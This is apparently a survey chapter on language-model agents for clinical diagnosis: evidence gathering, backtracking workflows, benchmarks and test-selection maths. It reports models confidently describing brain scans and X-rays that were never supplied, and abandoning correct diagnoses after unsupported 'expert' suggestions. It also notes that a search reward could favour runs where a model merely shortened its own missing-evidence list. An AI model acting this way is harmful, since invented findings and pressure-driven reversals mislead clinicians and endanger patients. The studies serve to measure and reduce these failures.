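MeDxAgent relies on a model's general knowledge to decide which finding would separate two diseases. Dai and colleagues instead compare successful and failed attempts at the same case. They had two Gemini models diagnose 573 hospital admissions, with four attempts at each. In 461 of the cases, some attempts were right and others wrong. The researchers paired wrong attempts with the most similar right attempt and sorted the findings into three groups:

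- Missing evidence: only the right attempt obtained it.
- Ignored evidence: both attempts obtained it, but only one reached the right diagnosis.
- Blocking evidence: only the wrong attempt obtained it, and it may be a good reason to keep that diagnosis.

A difference between two attempts may be irrelevant, so the researchers tested each finding separately. For a missing finding, they gave GPT-5.5 the evidence from the wrong attempt and asked which of the two diagnoses it supported better, then added only that finding and asked again. They kept the finding only if GPT-5.5 switched from the wrong diagnosis to the right one regardless of which diagnosis the question listed first.

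To test ignored evidence, the researchers pointed out the finding instead of adding it. To test blocking evidence, they added the finding to the correct attempt and checked whether the diagnosis changed from right to wrong. Only 692 of the 2,271 candidate findings (30.5%) passed.

These findings go into a graph that links pairs of easily confused diagnoses with the evidence that separates them and the action that obtains it. When a new patient resembles one of these pairs, CDEG can prompt the diagnosing agent to get a missing finding or, if there is nothing more to get, to reconsider a finding it already has.

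On 200 new hospital admissions, CDEG raised the accuracy of four models by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash gained the most, going from 41.5% to 53.0%. On 107 cases based on exam questions, the gains were 5.6 to 11.2 points. CDEG was not always the best method. On the hospital cases, Claude Sonnet 5 reached 61.0% with CDEG but 63.0% when given a similar successful case as an example instead.

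The improvement also came with new errors. For Gemini 3 Flash on the hospital cases, the published rates imply that CDEG corrected 39 of 117 wrong diagnoses and made 16 of 83 correct ones wrong. Some of these changes would probably occur in any second run, because the agent's choices are partly random.

The researchers then switched off parts of CDEG, again with Gemini 3 Flash on the hospital cases.

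| Version | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 41.5% |
| Prompts to obtain missing evidence only | 43.5% |
| Prompts to reconsider existing evidence only | 47.5% |
| Both kinds of prompt | 53.0% |
| Both, but using findings that had not passed the GPT-5.5 test | 43.5% |

Prompting the agent to get missing evidence added only two percentage points, or four patients out of 200. Reconsidering existing evidence helped more, and doing both helped most. The benefit depended heavily on choosing the right findings, since using the untested ones removed nearly all of it (last row).

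CDEG's retrieval rule may partly explain the small gain from new evidence. The rule uses a pair of diagnoses only if the patient's record already contains more than 60% of the findings linked to that pair. If a pair has two linked findings and one is missing, coverage is 50%, so CDEG never requests the other. A pair needs at least three linked findings for CDEG to detect a missing one, and the graph appears to average only about 2.6 per pair. A lower threshold would reveal more gaps but probably cause more irrelevant requests.

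### Missing evidence or misused evidence

Dai and colleagues also examined the 117 hospital cases that Gemini 3 Flash had got wrong on its own. They used GPT-5.5 to assign one of three verdicts to the evidence the agent held just before each diagnosis.

| Verdict | Meaning | Wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | The agent still lacked a finding needed to distinguish the correct diagnosis | 59 (50.4%) |
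| Sufficient | The evidence already favoured the correct diagnosis, but the agent chose another | 44 (37.6%) |
| Conflicting | The evidence supported competing diagnoses and did not settle between them | 14 (12.0%) |

The agent's next step depends on the verdict. If the evidence is already sufficient, the agent needs to reread it. If the evidence conflicts, an extra routine test may not help unless it can explain the contradiction.

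The audit may have overstated the proportion of cases with sufficient evidence. GPT-5.5 extracted the evidence without knowing any diagnosis, but it received the correct one before judging whether that evidence was sufficient, and evidence often looks more convincing to someone who knows the answer.

A system could not run the same audit on a new patient because it doesn't have the correct diagnosis. The audit also covered only wrong diagnoses, so it doesn't show how often the agent reached the right one on incomplete evidence.

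### Diagnosing from an image that is not there

Many models that accept images will answer as though they had received one when none was provided. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) call this the mirage effect in *Mirage*. A missing image should be the easiest gap to notice, since the system either received a file or did not.

Researchers wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, skin lesions and street scenes, and sent them to models without the images. GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%.

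Some of the replies could have harmed a patient. Gemini 3 Pro described a large stroke on a non-existent brain scan. GPT-5 wrote a structured report on a non-existent chest X-ray and concluded there was no acute abnormality. The second error may be harder to catch, because nobody has a reason to look again after a normal report.

To find out which diagnoses the models invent, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for each of five image types, including heart tracings and skin moles, to describe an image and give a final diagnosis. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases were more common in total. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

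In this experiment, the prompt falsely stated that one image was attached. That makes the model's mistake more understandable, but a hospital's software could create the same false record if an upload fails after the attachment has been logged. The researchers found that consumer chat apps detected missing images more often than the same companies' models did through their programming interfaces. Mentioning an attachment removed most of that advantage.

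In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues measured how often such answers happen to be right. They selected 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Each had five options, so guessing would score 20%.

| Model | Correct with image | Correct without image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% |
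| OpenAI o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% |

The models may have memorised some of the questions or learned which answers are common. GPT-4o had the lowest score without the image, 3.4%, because it usually refused to answer, which was the most appropriate behaviour.

Gu and colleagues also replaced one wrong option with "Unknown". The models' accuracy without images rose by about 5 to 8 points, apparently because they had one fewer plausible wrong answer to choose from. It would have fallen if they had used "Unknown" to abstain. However, the prompt allowed only an option as a reply, which discouraged the models from explaining that the image was missing.

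A model can decline to answer when the image is missing. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked open models whether particular findings were present on chest X-rays, with and without the image. Without it, Gemma-4-26B declined every question, but MedGemma-1.5-4B still gave 42.4% of the answers it had got right with the image, Qwen3-VL-32B gave 64.3%, and Mistral-Small-4-119B gave 86.0%.

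The researchers also replaced every X-ray with the same photograph of a cat. Gemma declined 1,599 of 1,852 questions, usually with the reply "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". Whenever Gemma, Qwen or MedGemma did answer, the answer was no, which treated an unknown finding as absent. When Asadi and colleagues asked for a diagnosis in an open-ended way, the answers more often named a disease, so the direction of the error seems to depend on how the user phrases the question.

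Even when the right image is present, the model may make little use of it. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced X-rays with ones from other patients, chosen so that the correct answer about the finding was reversed. The three models that used images most reliably still repeated about half of their originally correct answers, even though those answers were now wrong. LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question. A sufficiency check that only confirms an image is in the record would have passed all of these cases.

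Ordinary code can at least confirm that a file arrived and that its labels match the patient and the body part. Asadi and colleagues suggest testing whether the model used the image by comparing its answer with the one it gives without the image. They report that a heart-imaging system with such checks reduced its mirage rate to zero without losing diagnostic accuracy. But matching answers don't prove that the model didn't use the image. If a model tends to answer "no pneumonia" without an X-ray, the same answer is correct when it is given an X-ray of healthy lungs.

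Other researchers are trying to detect or prevent the problem inside the model. *Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for signs of it in a model's internal activity, and *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) tests detection with blank, noisy and unrelated images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training ten models to refuse blank or wrong images. Some of the trained models also refused valid images, at rates that varied between training runs, so a hospital would need to test the exact version it planned to use.

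## Sending the workflow back to an earlier stage

When a system finds that critical evidence is missing, it has to return to the stage that can supply that evidence and then revise any conclusions it reached without it. ClinicalAgents, which Ge and colleagues presented at a data-mining conference in August 2026, is a detailed design for doing this.

### How ClinicalAgents goes back

ClinicalAgents keeps a working memory for each patient, which all its agents share. It holds the evidence so far, the current hypotheses and a record of every action. Ge and colleagues describe a repeating cycle, with GPT-5.2 as the orchestrator in the main experiments:

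1. The orchestrator adds new evidence to the working memory and generates or updates the hypotheses.
2. It lists the critical evidence that is still missing and rates its confidence in the leading hypothesis from 0 to 1.
3. If the list contains even one item, a trigger fires and the case goes back.
4. The orchestrator chooses where to resume. A missing scan result should send the case to image interpretation, and a missing symptom should send it to information gathering.
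5. The system looks for the item in the case record or requests it. If the item is unavailable, the system marks it as unresolved.

The orchestrator reads the list of gaps and chooses the next action without a fixed table linking gaps to stages, so it could send a request for a missing X-ray to the wrong agent. For common gaps, a few rules in code would be more predictable.

Ge and colleagues don't explain what happens to an item after the system marks it as unresolved. If the item stays on the list, the trigger will keep firing until the system runs out of steps. If the system removes it, the list gets shorter even though the system has gathered no new information about the patient.

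### How it chooses the next action

ClinicalAgents uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search to choose between going back to an earlier stage and taking other actions. The orchestrator scores the possible actions and keeps the few that score highest. It then tries each of these several times, continuing for some steps each time, and picks the action with the best combination of average reward and initial score.

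The reward for each step before the last is:

reward = α × (items removed from the missing list) + β × (rise in confidence) − γ (only if neither improved)

The weights α, β and γ are settings. If the number of missing items rises, the first term is zero, and if confidence falls, the second term is zero. Suppose three items are missing and confidence is 0.6. If a CT result reduces the missing items to two and raises confidence to 0.7, the reward for that step is α + 0.1β. A step that changes nothing receives a penalty of γ.

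This formula rewards progress towards closing the case, which is not always progress towards the right diagnosis. For example, an X-ray that contradicts the leading hypothesis should lower confidence and may add items to the list, so the formula gives it the same penalty as a useless step. Later steps can offset this penalty because the search adds up rewards over the whole trial run.

A more serious problem is that the same model writes the list, rates the confidence and scores the actions. The list gets shorter when GPT-5.2 finds a missing result, but also when it leaves out an item it listed before or merges two items into one. Ge and colleagues don't train the model on this reward, so the model can't learn to exploit it, but the search will still favour trial runs in which the list happened to shrink. It would be safer to store the list and let code cross off an item only when its result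 arrives.

Ge and colleagues limit the process to four steps, and it can end sooner if the orchestrator reaches a confident diagnosis. A step is probably a whole round of hypothesis and checking, since four single actions could not cover MedChain's five stages.

### Results on MedChain

Ge and colleagues tested the system on 2,023 MedChain cases that include images. They compared it with a plain pipeline, in which GPT-5.2 works through the stages in a fixed order, and with other multi-agent systems running on the same model, the best of which was MedChain-Agent.

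| Stage | Plain GPT-5.2 pipeline | MedChain-Agent | ClinicalAgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral, main department | 0.5467 | 0.5937 | 0.6243 |
| Referral, subdepartment | 0.3045 | 0.3531 | 0.3543 |
| Test ordering | 0.3870 | 0.4382 | 0.4820 |
| Image examination | 0.4276 | 0.4528 | 0.4800 |
| Diagnosis | 0.5754 | 0.5863 | 0.5976 |
| Treatment | 0.4716 | 0.5041 | 0.5259 |
| Average | 0.4521 | 0.4880 | 0.5107 |

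Compared with the plain pipeline, ClinicalAgents gained most in test ordering (0.095) and least in diagnosis (0.022). Gemini 2.5 Pro rated each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and the diagnosis score is that rating divided by 5, so the average rating rose from 2.88 to 2.99. Gemini's ratings agreed well with those of two clinicians on 202 other cases, so the true gain is probably not much larger.

Other models also improved more in test ordering than in diagnosis. DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.109 in test ordering and 0.046 in diagnosis, and Qwen3-VL gained 0.085 and 0.011. Better test ordering may not lead to much better diagnosis on this benchmark. In Liu and colleagues' tests, even giving GPT-4o-mini every examination result improved its diagnoses only modestly.

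The test-ordering score also measures agreement with the tests in the reference answer. ClinicalAgents can look up other MedChain cases, which may show which tests the doctors in this dataset usually order.

To find out which parts of the system helped, the researchers added them to the plain pipeline in different combinations.

| Version | Test ordering | Diagnosis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pipeline | 0.3870 | 0.5754 | 0.4521 |
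| With working memory, guidelines and past cases | 0.4157 | 0.5811 | 0.4762 |
| With working memory, search and backtracking | 0.4649 | 0.5914 | 0.4962 |
| Full system | 0.4820 | 0.5976 | 0.5107 |

Search and backtracking together account for the difference between the second row and the last, which is 0.035 on average and 0.017 for diagnosis. Ge and colleagues did not test the search without backtracking, so how much backtracking contributes is unknown.

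ClinicalAgents also answered four sets of single medical questions, which rarely triggered backtracking. It averaged 0.8053 to MedChain-Agent's 0.7990, and the improvements were not statistically significant. This is consistent with backtracking having produced the gains on MedChain, but a single question also gives the search much less to explore.

ClinicalAgents used 23,438 tokens per case, took about six minutes and cost 6.6 US cents, compared with 8.8 cents for MedChain-Agent. Running the plain pipeline seven times and taking a majority vote cost 30 cents and scored only 0.4583, so the gain doesn't come simply from using more computation.

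The comparison of token use leaves out a single run of the plain pipeline. Three runs used about 45,000 tokens, so one run must use about 15,000, and ClinicalAgents uses roughly one and a half times that. This is a small increase for what it does. But with so few extra tokens, the search can't have tried many actions through to the end, and a simple loop of checking and going back might do nearly as well.

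### A solved case and a failed one

In the successful case, the patient had a recurring cough with pus in the sputum, a low fever and weight loss. The system's first hypothesis was ordinary bacterial pneumonia, and it ordered a chest X-ray and blood tests. The blood tests supported an infection, but the X-ray showed a mass with spiky edges and a cavity at the top of the lung. Pneumonia could not explain these findings, so the system returned to its hypotheses and added lung cancer and tuberculosis. A detailed CT scan, a biopsy and tests for tuberculosis confirmed that the patient had all three diseases.

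In this case, the workflow went back because a finding did not fit, rather than because one was missing. That is a good reason to go back, but a trigger based on missing items will fire only if the model responds to the finding by listing new tests.

In the failed case, the system had to identify five conditions in a patient with advanced cervical cancer who had rectal bleeding after chemotherapy and radiotherapy. It started with eight hypotheses, ordered three rounds of tests and went back twice. It confirmed a fast heart rhythm, fluid around the lungs and a lung infection, and it ruled out anaemia from blood loss. It then requested scans of the pelvis and abdomen, but the record didn't contain them. Four hypotheses remained unresolved, including two of the correct ones, viral hepatitis and hydronephrosis (a kidney swollen with urine).

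The missing examinations only partly explain the failure, although Ge and colleagues attribute it to them. The initial description of the patient already mentioned hydronephrosis, so the system requested proof of a finding that was in the record. This looks more like over-abstention than a lack of evidence.

Still, the case shows a limit of the MedChain benchmark. Its records are fixed, so a system that returns to an earlier stage can retrieve a result that the patient's doctors obtained, or reread an image, but it can't perform a new test.

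### What the recovery rate means

Ge and colleagues report that when the first hypothesis was wrong, the system returned to an earlier stage in 83% of cases and reached the correct diagnosis in 64%. This apparently large benefit is hard to reconcile with a gain of a tenth of a point in the average rating.

Suppose that a correct final diagnosis gets at least 4 points out of 5, a wrong one gets at least 1, and the system never replaces a correct hypothesis with a wrong one. Let w be the share of cases in which the first hypothesis was wrong. The system failed to recover in 36% of these, so:

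average rating ≥ 4 × (1 − 0.36w) + 1 × 0.36w = 4 − 1.08w

The actual average was 2.99, which under these assumptions means the first hypothesis was wrong in at least 94% of cases (w ≥ 0.94). If it was wrong less often, either the researchers counted some lower-rated diagnoses as correct or the system abandoned many correct hypotheses.

Nearly all the first hypotheses may have been wrong. In the successful case, the system formed its first hypothesis from the symptoms alone, and the patient had three diseases. But the plain pipeline, which uses the same model, averaged 2.88 without ever going back. If its first hypotheses were just as bad, it must have corrected most of them by reading the examination results as it moved forward.

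So the 64% can't be the effect of backtracking alone. To measure that effect, researchers would need to rerun the same cases without backtracking and count the recoveries.

The 83% is also difficult to interpret, because Ge and colleagues don't report how often the system went back when its first hypothesis was right. If it did so just as often, the trigger doesn't distinguish correct hypotheses from incorrect ones. The researchers also report that the system excluded at least one unsupported hypothesis in 94% of cases, but not how often it excluded a correct one.

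### What a return has to undo

When a missing finding is reported, the system has to withdraw any conclusion that depended on its absence. For example, a system might have counted the breathless woman's unknown findings as absent, classified a clot as "unlikely" and ruled it out after a normal D-dimer test.

A later check sends the case back to history-taking, where the patient reports recent surgery and an earlier clot. These make a new clot "likely". Her heart rate and D-dimer result are still valid, but the system has to withdraw the "unlikely" classification and the conclusion that she has no clot, which was based on that classification.

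A system can reliably return to an earlier stage only if it records which findings support each conclusion. The published design of ClinicalAgents doesn't record this. Its evidence set only grows, and the orchestrator revises the list of hypotheses as a whole. If an agent misreads an X-ray and records "clear lungs", a later CT scan showing pneumonia adds a second entry without removing the first. The orchestrator then has to detect the contradiction without a record of which conclusions relied on the X-ray.

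*RadOnc-Agent* (Jiang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiotherapy system that labels each output with the function that produced it and with the patient, treatment course and plan it belongs to. A designer could use such labels to find everything that needs redoing after a correction.

The labels also help prevent mix-ups when a system fetches a result. In 360 test runs, the researchers swapped in an identifier that did not match the patient, course or plan. None of the mismatched requests went through when the system's checks were on, compared with 343 when they were off.

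The model's own earlier diagnosis can also influence the new one if it is still in the prompt. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence* (2026) uses intensive-care records to separate this influence from that of the evidence, varying the respiratory findings independently of the model's earlier judgement supplied in the prompt. The researchers conclude that a model's earlier judgements and new patient evidence are not interchangeable.

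As a precaution, the system can hide the old diagnosis after returning to an earlier stage and ask the model to diagnose again from the findings. It should still keep the findings. When Jiang and colleagues cleared their system's saved context and previous outputs after every turn, the share of workflows it completed fell from 96.5% to 84.0%.

### Whether models revise when new evidence arrives

Returning to an earlier stage helps only if the model changes its diagnosis when the new finding warrants it. The stronger models did this fairly well on the benchmark from Fang and colleagues, which presents all the findings in sequence. On the MedQA cases, GPT-5-mini corrected about 85% of its wrong first answers as more findings came in and abandoned about 2% of its correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made fewer early mistakes and corrected about half of them. Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, lost more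 correct answers than it gained.

Revision seems to be much harder when the model has to obtain the evidence itself. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) recorded the model's diagnosis at six points in each of 181 cases. Of the 630 steps that began with a wrong diagnosis, 572 (91%) also ended with one. A new fact arrived in 330 of the 630 steps, and the diagnosis became correct in 58 of them (18%). It never became correct in the other 300.

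The result of zero out of 300 strongly supports fetching new evidence rather than asking the model to think again. The 18% is less encouraging. It covers single steps, so a model could still reach the correct diagnosis after several, but in 95 of the 181 cases all six diagnoses were wrong. The cases from Fang and colleagues are easier because the model chooses from a list of answers and eventually receives every finding.

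*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a model that diagnosed a lymphoma-like disease that can follow a transplant. The model kept this diagnosis even when pathology data became available that would have distinguished the disease from a rare blood cancer.

Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Acting*, tested whether models act on the evidence they identify, using the WARD benchmark. They divided 40 long hospital cases into 240 checkpoints. At each one, the model saw everything available so far and had to list the relevant evidence, the patient's current state and the next actions. Even when models had identified a relevant finding, they missed 74% to 91% of the conclusions and critical actions linked to it. When something new became part of the patient's state, they included it straight away at most 16% of the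 time.

Three physicians who completed 50 of the checkpoints averaged 28% for the patient's state and 35% for next actions, compared with 15% and 16% for the models. The physicians did better, but their scores were also low, so some of the models' low scores must come from the task and its strict scoring. WARD also hides a model's earlier answers at each checkpoint, so these results do not show how well models correct themselves.

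In one WARD case, a woman was being treated for a thyroid tumour, and two reports on her cell samples had arrived. Qwen3-14B restated both results correctly, then listed the same reports as pending and gave them as a reason to keep investigating. A system acting on that list would return to an earlier stage to get results it already had. Code could prevent this by checking each supposedly missing item against the record.

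New results can also prompt a model to answer too soon. Fang and colleagues varied when laboratory results appeared in ten-turn cases. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer on the same turn as the results in 75% of cases when they came at turn 2, and in 14% when they came at turn 5. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 36 cases, and the model had often already answered by turn 5. Repeating the whole sufficiency check after each return would still be sensible, because a new result may fill one gap and leave another.

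### Opinions without new evidence

Returning to an earlier stage may produce only an opinion, such as a second agent saying that the patient has pneumonia, with no new evidence. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how seven models respond to this kind of advice. They gave the models the full evidence for 1,035 cases and asked for a diagnosis. They then presented a wrong diagnosis as the opinion of either experienced clinicians or neighbours with no medical training, and asked the models to reconsider. The models could abstain.

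The table shows how often a correct diagnosis was lost, as a share of all cases.

| Model | Became wrong after clinicians' advice | Became an abstention after clinicians' advice | Became wrong after neighbours' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.2% | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.7% | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.3% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 30.9% | 7.4% | 1.2% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 19.5% | 4.8% | 4.3% |
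| Med42-70B | 33.1% | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| Med42-8B | 37.3% | 2.8% | 5.6% |

All seven models switched to a wrong diagnosis more often than they abstained. The last four models in the table, all adapted for medicine, were the most easily misled. When GPT-5-mini replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one after the clinicians' advice, it adopted the suggested disease 88% of the time.

The models gave up a correct diagnosis when nothing about the patient had changed. This is a problem even though it is reasonable to give some weight to experienced clinicians, who are often right. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) found a similar weakness when researchers repeatedly pressured models without new evidence, for instance by appealing to authority.

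Agreement among opinions also had a strong effect. In one experiment, the researchers described a panel of five clinicians who disagreed. GPT-5-mini was right in 62% of cases when one of the five supported the correct diagnosis and in 90% when four did, even though the clinical findings were the same. Several agents running on the same model could easily share a mistake, so their agreement should count for less than agreement among independent doctors.

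The exact accuracies in *ROUNDS* are uncertain because GPT-5-mini judged the answers that simple rules could not score, and two resident physicians who reviewed a sample confirmed only 69% of the matches it accepted. It is still fairly clear from the results that when a workflow is sent back to an earlier stage, that stage should return the finding itself, such as the measurement or the passage from the report, and keep any suggested diagnosis separate.

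### Keeping returns from becoming a loop

A system that goes back whenever information is missing could loop forever, because no patient's record is ever complete. The simplest protection is a cap on the number of steps, such as the limit of four in ClinicalAgents, although a cap doesn't make the steps more useful.

The second part of WARD shows this. Four models each had ten cases to manage, choosing one action at a time, usually with a limit of 40 actions. Only one of the 40 runs reached the end. A scripted policy that knew the correct path finished all ten cases in at most 38 actions each, so the limit allowed enough actions to finish. Raising it to 60 did not lead to any more completed cases.

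Technical failures ended 13 of the 39 unfinished runs. The clinicians who reviewed the runs found repeated or prolonged stagnation in 30 of the 39 and a failure to adapt to new evidence in 16. Some of the apparent stagnation was reasonable care that the simulation did not reward. In five failed runs that Ding and colleagues examined closely, 24 of the 168 actions that made no progress were clinically sensible.

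In one run, GPT-5.6-SOL was treating a woman with a breast lump and twice tried to perform a biopsy before the necessary steps were complete. Between and after these attempts, it successfully returned to an earlier stage by obtaining the assessment and consent records and an ultrasound scan, and the biopsy then went ahead. But after reading the biopsy result, the model took 31 more actions without making any progress. It requested the same tumour tests twice in a row and later requested the record of an operation that had not taken place.

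A limit for each missing item would probably work better than a single overall cap. The system could try once or twice to obtain an item, then mark it as unobtainable and stop going back for it. It should also repeat a search only if it has a new finding or a source it hasn't tried. In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, only 39% of requests succeeded when the request just before them was a duplicate or matched nothing.

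If the system reaches its limit while an unresolved item could still change the diagnosis, it should abstain or defer rather than diagnose.

### When the missing input is easy to name

Jiang and colleagues' radiotherapy system recovers from missing information much more reliably, because its task is easier. It uses GPT-5.2 to choose among 26 functions, such as outlining organs on a scan or predicting a radiation dose. Each function has a fixed list of required inputs, so missing information appears as an empty field, and code can block the function from running until someone fills it.

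The researchers withheld a required input in 24 runs on real patients' records. The system recovered, meaning it resolved the gap and completed the planned sequence, in all 12 runs that went from the treatment decision to planning and in 11 of the 12 that went from planning to adjusting the treatment.

In 1,560 runs with single requests that lacked an input, GPT-5.2 tried to continue anyway in 44 (2.8%), and a simple rule in the code blocked every attempt.

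In longer workflows, 21 of 600 scripted runs were incomplete. Nine of these failed because the system did not pass an earlier output to the next function, and only two failed because of an unresolved missing input. A diagnostic system could similarly obtain the right test result but fail to pass it to the diagnosing agent.

These recovery rates are weak evidence of how a system would perform in diagnosis, because it would first have to work out which of many possible findings matters. In the scripted tests, the researchers also supplied the missing input once the system asked for it. In practice, a patient may not know the answer, and a laboratory may take days to return a result.

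## Choosing and obtaining the missing evidence

Once a system has listed the missing findings, it still has to choose which one to get first. The breathless woman has three missing findings, and a doctor could also order a D-dimer test or a scan. The best choice depends on how much each result is likely to change the decision and on the money, time and risk to the patient involved in getting it.

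### Expected information gain

One way to compare tests is by how much uncertainty each is likely to remove. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is calculated from the probability p of each diagnosis on the list:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Entropy is zero when one diagnosis is certain and one bit when two are equally likely. A test's expected information gain is the entropy before the test minus the average entropy after it, weighting each possible result by its probability.

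The hypothetical patient from the discussion of treatment thresholds has a 20% chance of having a disease, which corresponds to 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The hospital has a blood test with 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity, and a scan with 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Blood test | Scan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive result | 59% | 25% |
| Probability of disease after a positive result | 32% | 68% |
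| Probability of disease after a negative result | 2.4% | 4% |
| Average entropy after the test | 0.60 bits | 0.41 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0.12 bits | 0.31 bits |

The scan gains more than twice as much information, so a system that looked only at information would scan everyone.

A useful result can also increase uncertainty. A positive blood test raises the probability from 20% to 32%, which is closer to an even chance, so entropy rises from 0.72 to 0.91 bits. Before ordering a test, a system should therefore judge it by its average effect across the possible results.

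### Cost, delay and risk

Information gain takes no account of what the clinician will do with the result. A better measure is the test's net value:

net value = (average outcome with the result) − (average outcome without it) − price − harm from the test − harm from waiting

All of these have to be on the same scale. In the example, the benefit of treating a sick patient is four times the harm of treating someone without the disease, so the harm counts as one unit and the benefit as four. At a 20% probability of disease, treating everyone and treating no one both have a net benefit of zero. The table shows what testing achieves for 1,000 such patients, assuming that the two tests make their errors independently.

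| Strategy | Scans | Sick patients treated | Others treated | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test only | 0 | 190 | 400 | 360 |
| Scan only | 1,000 | 170 | 80 | 600 |
| Blood test, then a scan if positive | 590 | 161.5 | 40 | 606 |

Starting with the less informative test does slightly better and saves 410 scans. If the money, radiation and staff time for each scan count as a loss of 0.1 units, and the blood test counts as no loss, the two-step strategy leads 547 to 500.

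But if waiting for the blood result reduced the benefit of treatment by a tenth, the two-step total would fall to about 482, and scanning at once would be better. Such delays matter most for unstable patients.

These calculations need reliable probabilities and agreed values for benefit and harm, which are as hard to find here as for the treatment threshold. A designer who lacks them can still put questions and simple examinations first, since they cost little and rarely cause harm.

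### How over-testing causes harm

Suppose a system orders the same scan for 1,000 patients who each have a 1% chance of the disease. Ten have the disease, and the scan detects eight or nine of them. Of the 990 others, 99 test positive, so more than nine in ten positive results are false.

A positive scan raises these patients' probability of disease only to about 8%, still below the 20% needed for treatment. By this calculation, nobody should have had the scan. But few doctors would ignore a positive result, and the usual next step is another test. If they biopsied every patient with a positive scan, and one biopsy in 100 caused serious bleeding, the biopsies would seriously harm about one patient.

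Large panels of blood tests have the same problem. Laboratories commonly set the normal range so that 95% of healthy people fall inside it. With 20 independent tests, 64% of healthy people would have at least one abnormal result (1 − 0.95²⁰). The true share is lower because many blood values rise and fall together, but a system that orders every test will still find abnormal results to follow up in many healthy people.

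Extra tests can also find real abnormalities that would never have made the patient ill, and treating those brings only side effects. An evidence-sufficiency check could make over-testing worse, because it looks for missing items and every record has some.

### The first tests of evidence gathering

Two studies from 2024 showed that language models gathered evidence poorly. MediQ, a benchmark that turns medical exam questions into conversations, withheld most of the case and let the model ask for more. Simply telling the models of that time to ask questions made their answers worse.

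Hager and colleagues tested open models built on Llama 2, released in 2023, using the records of about 2,400 real hospital patients with one of four abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis. The models were less accurate than doctors and often failed to order the examinations that guidelines require. They did even worse when they had to request the information themselves.

Models have improved greatly since then, but they still lose accuracy when they have to collect the evidence themselves. In *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Long, Bao and Wei (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 cases from five sources, including exam questions, rare diseases and real hospital records. They split each case into individual facts, giving the symptoms and history to a simulated patient and the examination and test results to a simulated "reporter". The model had up to 16 turns to ask questions, request tests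 and give a diagnosis.

The table shows results for five of the models, averaged over the five sources.

| Model | Correct with the whole case supplied | Correct when gathering evidence itself | Share of the case's facts it collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.0% | 56.8% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.9% | 40.7% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 70.8% | 46.5% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.1% | 32.2% | 49.4% |
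| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5% | 22.3% | 50.1% |

Across all ten models, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on average, and by about 27 points on the rare diseases.

Models that diagnose accurately aren't necessarily good at gathering evidence. GPT-5 collected fewer facts than Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, but its diagnoses were correct more than twice as often. GPT-5-mini did better than DeepSeek-v3.2 when given the whole case, but worse when the models had to ask for the information.

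The share of facts collected is a crude measure because it counts every fact in the case as necessary. A doctor who went straight to the decisive test would score much lower than a system that asked about everything.

### OncoRounds

OncoRounds, a July 2026 benchmark, tests how models gather evidence in blood cancer, a difficult speciality. A blood-cancer specialist wrote 20 complex cases, many about patients who had relapsed or not responded to treatment. Each case has three rounds: a first outpatient visit, a hospital work-up, and a final round with genetic and other detailed results. The model can request one item per turn. In every round it must give a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan.

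*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* reports an average score of 56.3% across 32 models, with the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scoring 68.1%. These scores combine the diagnosis, the alternatives and the treatment, with half marks for partly correct answers, so they are not the share of patients diagnosed correctly.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
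| Average number of requests | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of available information obtained | 56.8% | 56.7% | 25.7% |
| Fully correct diagnoses | 48.7% | not given | 41.6% |
| Completely wrong diagnoses | 17.0% | not given | 11.6% |

The drop in the last round matters because the choice of treatment often depends on genetic results that are available only then. The researchers suggest that the long record of earlier turns may have made the models less thorough. The models may also have asked less because they had already settled on a diagnosis.

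Models that obtained more of the available information tended to score higher overall (R = 0.69), a correlation that accounts for about half of the variation in scores between models. This doesn't prove that asking more would improve a given model, because a better model may be better at both asking and reasoning. In Long and colleagues' tests, the Qwen models asked a lot and still diagnosed poorly.

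Only 34.4% of the diagnoses that were wrong in the first round were correct by the third, while 50.8% of the correct ones got worse. Both figures make the models look less capable than they were, because the researchers counted partly correct diagnoses as wrong and the third round demanded more detail. In one case, 26 of 29 correct early diagnoses "deteriorated" because the models recognised the change to acute myeloid leukaemia but didn't specify its full subtype and risk group.

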